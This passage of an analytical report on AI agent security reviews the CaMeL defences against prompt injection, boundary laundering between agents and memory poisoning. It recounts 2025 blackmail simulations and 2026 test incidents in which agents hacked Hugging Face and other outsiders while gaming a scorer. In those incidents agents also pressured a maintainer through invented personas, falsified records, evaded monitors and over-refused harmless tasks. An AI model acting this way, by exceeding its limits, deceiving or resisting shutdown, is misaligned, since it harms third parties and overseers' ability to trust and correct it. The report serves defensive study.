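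Much of the loss arises because CaMeL's privileged model has to write the whole program before any tool runs, whereas an ordinary agent can adjust to what each tool returns. If the model hasn't been told that a calendar tool returns dates with the day first, the program may fail. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output before their agents worked reasonably well.

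Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

The policies provide much of the protection, but they also account for some of the drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent built on the model MiMo-v2.5 when CaMeL's policy checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues, however, saw hardly any successful attacks without the policies, so the value of a policy depends on what the attacker is trying to do.

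### What CaMeL does not cover

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. If an attacker persuades an employee to paste a malicious paragraph into that request, the privileged model treats the paragraph as an instruction from the user. Tallam and Miller suggest screening requests first, but this would reintroduce a classifier, which would sometimes make errors.

Some requests deliberately give a document authority over the agent. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the *LLMbda Calculus* reruns without policy checks, the privileged model wrote a loop that could turn each instruction in the file into a tool call. The program did what the user asked, which gave whoever wrote the file control of the agent. Other defences that track information flow fail on similar tasks, and *The LLMbda Calculus* treats this as a limit of the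 whole approach. A policy can still forbid certain payments or recipients, but it can't determine which of the file's instructions the user would have wanted.

CaMeL also doesn't check what the agent tells people. If a hostile PDF contains an instruction to forward the file to an outside address, the agent's summary might repeat the instruction, and a reader might follow it.

Secrets can also leak indirectly. Tallam and Miller describe a program that contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number. No message contains the secret, but the website's owner can learn it by counting the visits. Limiting the number of repetitions would reduce this leak.

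A company also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and inconsistent rules when there are hundreds of tools. Both work for a security company, and they offer no field data on how often this happens.

Agents that operate a screen need a further adaptation, because the privileged model can't predict which window will appear next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the privileged model writes a plan with loops and branches for different screens. The quarantined model describes each screenshot, and a checker stops the task if it detects an attack. A false screen can influence more choices when the plan has more branches.

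### Hostile content passing between agents

A system of agents can be insecure even when CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents built on GPT-5.2. An orchestrator took the user's request, a second agent searched a database, and a third sent notifications. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, a messaging service. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

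The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted text as data, and their plans didn't change. The orchestrator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model treated the whole message as a trusted request. The agent sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

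They also proved that any hierarchy of two or more agents has this problem if at least one agent has a tool that returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that users can ask an agent to call any of its tools and pass the result to another tool or agent. If the agent with the untrusted tool has a subordinate, some request will lead it to put the tool's output into the subordinate's instructions. If it has only a superior, some request will lead the superior to include the agent's answer in a new instruction to that agent. Either way, untrusted data shapes an agent's plan. The proof shows that a vulnerable request exists, not that most requests are vulnerable.

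The remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into two parts. One contains instructions and may not include anything derived from a tool's output. The other contains data, which the receiving agent's program can use but its privileged model can't see. In the Slack example, the instruction would be to send the supplied text to the supplied recipient, and the applicants' details would go in the data part with their labels attached. The interpreter enforces the division, so an orchestrator's mistake can't undo it.

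Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by another 3.2 percentage points on average. The attacks came from an existing benchmark, and the researchers warn that their age, rather than real immunity, may explain why none succeeded against GPT-5.5 without any CaMeL. Fable 5's low attack success rate may partly reflect excessive caution, since it refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated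 the benchmark with attacks.

Multi-CaMeL works only where one company controls all the agents. An outside agent can send any message. OpenAI tested how its models respond to outside agents by giving an agent a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board for agents. Posts on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and the defence again depends on the model's judgement.

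### Memory poisoning

A saved note works like a message from the agent to itself in a later session, so it can obscure the source of hostile text in much the same way. In the earlier example of a supplier's changed bank account, the harness loads the note along with the company's own instructions, and nothing marks it as a stranger's claim. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an attacker can also change an agent's memory gradually, through small entries that are hard to detect.

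Classifiers have particular difficulty here because a statement like "Our account number has changed" contains no command, and honest suppliers write it too. The statement is harmful only if it is false, which a classifier can't determine from the email.

Researchers have tested memory poisoning far less than ordinary injection. Few benchmarks besides AgentLAB cover it, and the tests in the September system cards mainly measured whether an agent took a harmful action during a task. An agent that saves a false note and does nothing else could pass such a test, so a low injection rate is only indirect evidence that an agent resists memory poisoning.

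The natural defence is to store each note with a label recording its source and apply the same policies when the agent uses the note. Tallam and Miller propose a similar label for uploaded files, so that a policy can keep the files' contents out of payments and outgoing email. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested labels passed between agents, not between sessions, so their results don't show how well labels would work for memory. Labels also accumulate over time, until the agent can do little with its notes.

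Simpler measures avoid part of the problem. The company can delete notes after each task, or let the agent remember customers' preferences but never payment details. If the payment system always takes account numbers from the finance department's records, a false note can't redirect a payment. A false note may still lead the agent to give customers wrong information, so the company also needs a way to find and remove every note that came from a particular email.

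### The limits of human approval

Companies often rely on an employee to stop whatever the other defences miss. But if one request in 10,000 is hostile and an employee reviews 100 a day, they will see a hostile one about every 100 working days. They learn from the harmless requests in between that clicking "approve" is safe. The Frontier Model Forum adds that reviewing each output individually becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel.

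The best evidence is still Anthropic's study of paid developers, most of whom did not refuse a clearly dangerous command. Paid participants may be less careful than they would be with their own company's files, but a real attacker would try to make the command look harmless. An employee who sees only "Delete file 13?" has less information than the agent that read the false policy about tracking files.

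Another OpenAI test suggests that asking the user at the right moments can still help. OpenAI placed models in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, then gave them a policy on when to stop and ask. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and harmful outcomes overall from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, which made fewer mistakes to begin with, the overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The figures don't measure how carefully a busy person would read the question.

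A policy of asking the user for approval is only an instruction to the model, so an injection might cause the agent to skip this step. For the most serious actions, the harness should require approval whatever the model does.

Tallam and Miller suggest dividing actions by risk to keep approval requests rare. The agent could read ordinary internal data without asking. It would need a quick confirmation to change the user's own files on the basis of untrusted data, and a stricter check, with more than one proof of identity, to send email or money outside the company. In these requests, CaMeL's labels could show the employee that the deletion originated in an external email. An experiment like Anthropic's could test whether people would then refuse more often.

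### Whether prompt injection will be solved or only managed

Some observers think prompt injection is nearly solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July that no attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. The best argument for this view is that a solution doesn't require a perfect model. Auto mode checks both the text coming in and the actions going out, so an attacker has to beat two layers as well as the model. CaMeL goes further and removes whole classes of attack by design. Its main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks, but this loss tends to shrink as models improve.

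Others expect prompt injection to remain a problem. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that it was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), and Britain's NCSC doubts that anyone will ever eliminate it. Their strongest argument is that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds, so a defence that blocked all such instructions would stop the agent from doing some of its jobs.

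Both sides have a point, because they have different agents in mind. An agent with a fixed task and well-written policies can come close to full protection, at least against attacks that need an action outside its plan. A general assistant that takes direction from whatever it reads can't, and the test results for this kind of agent support the pessimists. Opus 5 did so much worse against the stronger version of Shade that a low rate of successful attacks today is weak evidence of how well an agent will resist next year's attackers. Treating the problem as solved would be justified only after long and varied testing by outsiders, with attacks designed to beat each defence.

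Until then, a company risks more by dropping its limits too early than by keeping them longer than necessary, because it may lose its customers' records rather than just some convenience.

### Their place on the grid

The ratings in the next table apply the four-level scale to this evidence and are a synthesis.

| Risk | When it arises | Maturity of the defence | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection against a general assistant | When it first reads outsiders' text | Partial | Contain and limit |
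| Injection against a fixed-task agent under CaMeL | When it first reads outsiders' text | Experimental | Contain and limit |
| Hostile content between a company's own agents | When a second agent starts work | Experimental | Research and watch, then contain and limit |
| Hostile messages from outside agents | When outside agents can reach the company's agent | Partial | Build before the trigger, then contain and limit |
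| Memory poisoning | When the agent keeps notes on outsiders' text | Experimental | Research and watch, then contain and limit |
| Careless approval | When people first approve the agent's actions | Partial if requests are rare | Contain and limit |

CaMeL rates below the defences of a general assistant, even though it blocked more attacks, because the evidence for it comes from benchmarks. Trained models and classifiers have protected real products, and their weaknesses are better known. A company that deployed CaMeL and let outside testers attack it for several months might justify a higher rating for its own agent.

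The company decides when the risks from memory and from a second agent begin. If the mailbox agent can answer questions about orders without saved notes, the company can leave memory off until it has tested a way to trace and delete those notes.

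## Harm that no attacker asked for, from test incidents to worst cases

An agent can do serious harm even if nobody sends it hostile text. Until 2026, most of the evidence for this came from simulations in which models deceived or threatened people at fictional companies. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents under test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

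### The blackmail simulations of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model handled email for a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened him in 96% of runs without being told to, and leading models from other companies also did so in most runs.

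Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* recalls that critics found such scenarios too contrived or simplistic to predict real-world behaviour. The criticism had some merit, since Anthropic had put the threat and the secret close together and left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. Anthropic acknowledged these limits and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. In a further test, Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The study showed that a model could turn to blackmail without instructions, but not how often one would do so in a real office.

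Part of the objection doesn't apply to the 2026 incidents, because their targets were real. But these incidents don't confirm the blackmail result, since the agents caused harm while trying to complete a task, not to avoid a shutdown.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

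The trouble had begun during training on 12 May, when an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents then used the service as a message board and to reach the internet. One OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the leaders who handled a later security incident did not grasp its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and restarted the tests.

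By 8 July the agents had a new message board. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and copied private test material to a public page. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack three days later.

OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, after agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were behind the attack. This was nine days after the break-in and ten weeks after the first note.

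Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

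The agents were trying to cheat. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the board. The agents used a shortcut to work out the hidden texts within hours. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found the answers, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

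The instructions allowed only the specified flaw, and agents wrote that the attack was out of scope or unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage joined the attack anyway. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any other important removals. A bigger weakness is that the investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. Some of the attacking agents ran on that same model, and the investigators warn that its summaries may contain errors or be too charitable.

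### The British test

In AISI's incident, the agents already had internet access. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

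AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had started three days earlier. It found no resulting real-world harm, though it warned that in several cases only the vigilance of individual people had prevented harm.

AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and disabled the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the exercise look impossible unless the agent went beyond its intended limits. That error can't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

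### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents, and in August it found a fourth, from January. In all four, a hacking exercise told Claude that it had no internet access, when an error had in fact left the connection open. Anthropic describes what the agents did:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.
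- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into an outside system, then stopped once it concluded that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had found no way to abandon its task.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after a similar error. On 18 September Google confirmed that a Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Irregular, a start-up that tests AI models, ran the exercises for both companies and traced Meta's case to a fault that Anthropic had already disclosed. A single supplier's mistake may therefore explain several of the containment failures, but not why models from different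 developers all attacked outsiders once they could.

| Whose test | Who was affected | How it came to light | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and others | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its agents | Nine days until OpenAI made the connection |
| AISI | An open-source maintainer and others | A general security alert | Three days |
| Anthropic | Several outside organisations | A search of old transcripts | About seven months for the January case |
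| Meta | One company | Meta's disclosure, a week after Anthropic's | Unclear |
| Google | Three companies | A newspaper's questions prompted the disclosure | About four months until the public knew |

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. The disclosures also include an incident outside any hacking exercise. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform sample tasks on random web pages, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went into the site's spam and never reached an officer. The false tip did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but the task was much closer to work a business might give an agent.

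### Misconfigured tests or misaligned models

Several critics blame the people who ran the tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," says Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's NCSC, points out in the same article that containment failed in different ways, but none of the testers had adequate monitoring. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. She also argues that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility.

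If the critics are right, engineers already know the remedy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to check that the sandbox is closed before each evaluation, confirm that the exercise has a solution, and monitor every run as it happens. Prompts should tell the model not to access the internet, rather than that it has no access, because that may be false.

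Others blame the models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in ways its creators did not intend. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research company Apollo Research, notes that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers even though all have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote. It now attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

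Experiments that vary the model or its setting support both explanations. Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from a fixed point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The choice of model made a large difference in roughly the same circumstances. The comparison may exaggerate that difference because the other models had to continue from steps Mythos 5 had taken.

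When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions of its public ChatGPT product, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A model with a dangerous tendency may therefore behave far better in a well-designed product.

Researchers also changed what they told the model about its situation. AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. In replays of the malicious package incident, Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. This suggests that it had not simply misunderstood a badly labelled test, since a correction should then have been enough to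 stop it. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, so misunderstanding probably played a larger part in that incident.

Training partly explains this behavior. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Anthropic had also removed some tasks from Mythos 5's training that rewarded a model for accepting failure, because it suspected they were making the model lazy. It now regrets this and thinks the removal probably contributed to the misalignment. But it has not found a single root cause, so nobody can be sure better training tasks would be enough.

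### Two ratings for one event

The incidents at Anthropic harmed outsiders only because the sandbox had an open connection and the model recklessly exceeded the limits of its task. The official definition of a control incident covers both conditions together without settling which deserves more attention. The company needs to rate each condition separately because the defences against them differ in maturity. The ratings below are a synthesis.

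| What went wrong | Main defence | Maturity | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone left the test connected to the internet | Check the isolation before each run | Established | Apply now |
| Agents broke through isolation that engineers had tested | Several layers of isolation, with live monitoring | Partial | Contain and limit |
| The model harmed outsiders to finish its task | Training that rewards stopping | Experimental | Contain and limit |

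The second row applies to OpenAI, whose agents combined previously unknown flaws. Khlaaf's claim that basic practice would have prevented the attack is too strong if it refers to the sandbox alone, but it is more convincing about monitoring. OpenAI already used a model to read the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that the current version of this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

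Training models to avoid such harm is rated experimental because most of the evidence comes from simulations. Anthropic ran a simulation resembling its own incidents and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate the danger to real systems. Progress is also uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never followed the harmful posts in the company's message-board test, but AISI found that in simulations it attempted unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

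A team that rates only the containment failure may choose a defence that the model's behaviour can defeat. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the malicious package incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Better monitoring is a sound response to the incidents, but testers have to try it against a model that explains away objections.

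Anthropic considers such attacks unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to hack anything and the usual safeguards are on. But any company can accidentally give an agent a task it can't complete. Suppose a shop tells its mailbox agent to recover money from a courier whose claims page no longer works. An agent with open web access might file the claim through another form under a false description. The shop can restrict the agent to approved sites the same day and make "I could not do this" an acceptable result, but it can't confirm that the model would never mislead anyone through those sites.

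### Cheating that spreads among agents

The Hugging Face attack suggests, but doesn't prove, that agents can lead one another into misconduct. Most of the participants ran on the same model and many faced an impossible exercise, so they might have cheated without seeing others do it. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving similar agents the same task and changing only what they see others do.

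The record of the attack still contains some evidence that the agents influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one agent reported a way into Hugging Face's systems, and the share then rose rapidly past 90%. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its task did not include attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

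Not every model follows other agents' bad examples. In Anthropic's simulation of the attack, the eight ordinary Claude models could also find a message board where other agents had left notes on how to proceed, and none of them attacked. This result may not hold for other models, or for live agents that pressure one another as OpenAI's did.

Testing each agent alone would miss this kind of influence, so companies should also test their agents as a team. OpenAI is building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Keeping agents from reading one another's working notes might also help, but it would remove some of the benefit of having a team.

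### Agents without an owner

In the most familiar worst case, an agent copies itself to computers that its operator doesn't control, pays its own running costs and keeps running despite everyone's attempts to stop it. No agent did this in the incidents above. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, and their activity fell sharply when many of their runs ended on 12 July.

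Agents have shown parts of the necessary behaviour in separate incidents. OpenAI's agents collected passwords and used a hijacked outside system as a base for further attacks. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number needed to register an email account. It failed, and found a free email service instead. In both incidents the agents sought resources to finish an exercise, and neither incident shows a lasting drive to survive.

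In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tasks that separately test the skills an agent would need to replicate itself. Success on these separate tasks is weaker evidence than a complete demonstration, because an independent agent would have to succeed at all of them in order, and keep succeeding while people looked for it.

The rest is inference. A runaway agent might download a freely available model instead of stealing its own from a well-guarded company, a step often assumed to be necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) places freely available models three to twelve months behind the leading closed ones. Downloading one would avoid a difficult theft, but the copy would run on a different model and might not continue the original agent's project. A person could also start such an agent on purpose and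 walk away from it. Defenders would face much the same problem in either case, since they would have no operator to contact.

### Misalignment hidden from tests

A model might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. There is also direct evidence that tests miss serious problems. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave as it did in July, because they had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The tests could have missed the problem even if the model hid nothing.

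Other findings look more like concealment. In follow-up interviews, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. At OpenAI, about 7% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues reviewed had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The falsifications were small trials aimed at the automated scorer, and the investigators found no sign that the agents meant to deceive people, though they say they could have missed more skilful tampering.

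A tester can't easily correct for a model that recognises tests, because the effect differs between studies. Opus 4 committed blackmail far less often when it stated that it was in a test, so an obvious test would understate the risk. In the 2026 simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, so those results may overstate it. AISI tested whether recent Claude models would sabotage AI safety research and could not rule out that recognising an evaluation changed their behaviour.

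Nobody has shown that a current model has a long-term aim that it deliberately hides from its developers. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises in its four incidents. This is evidence against the worst interpretation of those cases, but it is weaker evidence against the possibility that a model hides its goals well, because such a model would produce the same finding.

Defence against deliberate concealment rates as "none" on the maturity scale, because nobody can yet test reliably whether such a defence works. The horizon is also hard to set, because a company usually learns that a risk has arrived from an incident or a failed test, and concealment may produce neither. It is therefore safer not to rely on the "research and watch" cell for irreversible decisions, and to limit what an agent can do alone as if the risk were already present.

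### Many agents failing together

In early July, the combined activity of OpenAI's agents crashed an internal service, although no single agent was trying to do so. Later, agents divided up the work and recruited others to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results but help the group. The agents also interfered with one another's work. Although the group was not well organised, it achieved things that its members probably could not have managed alone.

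Many agents could also fail together without communicating, because many companies use the same few models. Imagine 1,000 companies that each run one agent, with a 1% chance on any given day that the agent makes a serious error. If the errors are independent, about ten companies have trouble each day, and more than 30 almost never do. If all the agents share one fault that is triggered on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 fail on the same day. A supplier that could help ten customers in a day might be unable to help a thousand, and the companies could not cover for one another.

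In the OpenAI incident, a large group of agents did damage outside their test. A collapse that spreads across companies and disrupts payments or deliveries is still an inference from that incident and from older automated systems such as stock trading. Its size would depend on how companies connect their agents, which few outsiders can observe.

### What the recommended controls leave open

Bengio and colleagues brought together more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Six call for narrow access, traceable identities, auditable records, checks before release, resistance to attack, and stability when several agents work together. The other four require that people be able to monitor, interrupt, understand and supervise agents already at work. Some of the practices behind these principles are mature enough to have tools that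 work across different products, but those for groups of agents and for the supply of agent components are still being researched.

For models that recognise tests or undermine supervision, the main report sets research priorities but offers no ready control. It calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. A company could follow all ten principles and still have no reliable way to detect a model's hidden aims.

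### Whether to spend on the worst cases now

Part of the case for investing early is that the known problem has been hard to fix. Developers have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop this behaviour, Hobbhahn says, and still can't. If reliable training takes several generations of models to develop, waiting for a catastrophe would leave too little time. By recent forecasts, a defence against covert sabotage is already late. The incidents so far have also exposed problems without doing much damage. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who formerly worked at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was normal practice, but that models are now capable enough for a failed test to do real damage.

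Sceptics can reply that research into distant scenarios would not have stopped any of these incidents. Closing connections, setting solvable exercises and having someone watch the runs would have prevented most of the harm. Bengio and colleagues themselves judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't help much unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

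There is a case for putting present harms first. Mitchell thinks the more immediate danger comes from people who deliberately equip capable agents to do damage. Bengio and colleagues report steep growth in cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery made with AI, both of which already hurt identifiable victims. Many companies also lack basic ways to limit or stop their agents. Spending on these problems has a more predictable return than guarding against a model that may never exist.

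The best reply is that misaligned action is already causing harm too. It affected outside organisations in 2026, and some ordinary controls become less reliable as models get better at breaking isolation and persuading monitors. Much of the spending also helps against both attacks and misaligned action. A sandbox that contains a hijacked agent will also limit a reckless one, and a protected log helps investigators whatever caused the damage.

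The two programmes still compete for skilled people and computing power. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run. How to divide the money depends on who is spending it. A company that buys its models can't retrain them, so it gains most from established controls, and it can guard against the worst cases by keeping agents away from irreversible decisions. Developers have to pay for both programmes because they control the training. If they don't research hidden misalignment or give outsiders enough access to do so, their customers will have no better protection against the worst cases than restricting which decisions agents can make.

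## How priorities should change as adoption grows

Even a company that buys its models decides how much access and freedom each agent gets. If it extends these in steps, it can deal with the risks of each step before taking the next. Several organisations have published schemes for doing this, but they disagree about what the steps are.

### Published schemes for sorting agents

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, starts from two properties. Agency is what an agent is permitted to do, meaning the systems it can reach and the changes it can make. Autonomy is how freely it acts within those permissions without a person's approval. AWS combines the two into four scopes and illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings:

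1. **No agency:** the agent compares two colleagues' calendars and suggests times, and a person books the meeting.
2. **Prescribed agency:** the agent proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user approves it.
3. **Supervised agency:** the user asks for a meeting, and the agent books the best slot without checking back.
4. **Full agency:** the agent reads the summary of a video call, finds that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the session without a request from anyone.

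The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes nearly the same distinction but calls agency "action-space". An agent's autonomy depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. Drawing on work from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, IMDA lists four degrees of involvement, from most to least. In the first, the agent proposes actions and a person reviews every one. In the second, the two collaborate, and the agent needs approval for significant steps such as writing to a database. In the third, it needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, it works without approval, and people observe it or audit its actions afterwards.

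The four stages in the next table are a synthesis of these schemes.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Closest AWS scope | Closest IMDA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded pilot | Read selected material and write drafts | No agency | Agent proposes, human operates |
| Supervised work | Make changes that a person has approved | Prescribed agency | Agent and human collaborate |
| Delegated work | Make most changes alone, with broad access | Supervised agency | Human approves critical steps or only observes |
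| Many agents | Exchange work with other agents, including outsiders' | Parts of full agency | No equivalent |

### Where the schemes disagree

AWS acknowledges that an agent can have a lot of agency and little autonomy, or the reverse, but both increase together across its scopes. IMDA plots them separately. One of its examples is a software agent that can search and read any file on its own but can't change anything. This agent doesn't fit AWS's scopes neatly, because the read-only scope is for agents that follow fixed steps and the next is for agents that can make approved changes. An agent that can read everything may pose a greater risk of data theft than one that can edit a few harmless files.

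The schemes also treat partial approval differently. In a post for public-sector customers, AWS assigns a system to scope 3 or higher if it can make any change that a person has not specifically approved. An agent that issues small refunds on its own but needs approval for large ones would therefore be in scope 3, even though a person still controls the largest losses. AWS's rule is easier to audit, but IMDA's finer distinctions are more useful to a company deciding which approvals to drop first.

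The four stages leave out who starts a task, because the possible damage depends more on what the agent can do once it has started. AWS reserves "full agency" for agents that start work without a person's request, but a mailbox agent that starts whenever an email arrives meets that condition from its first day, even if it can only save drafts.

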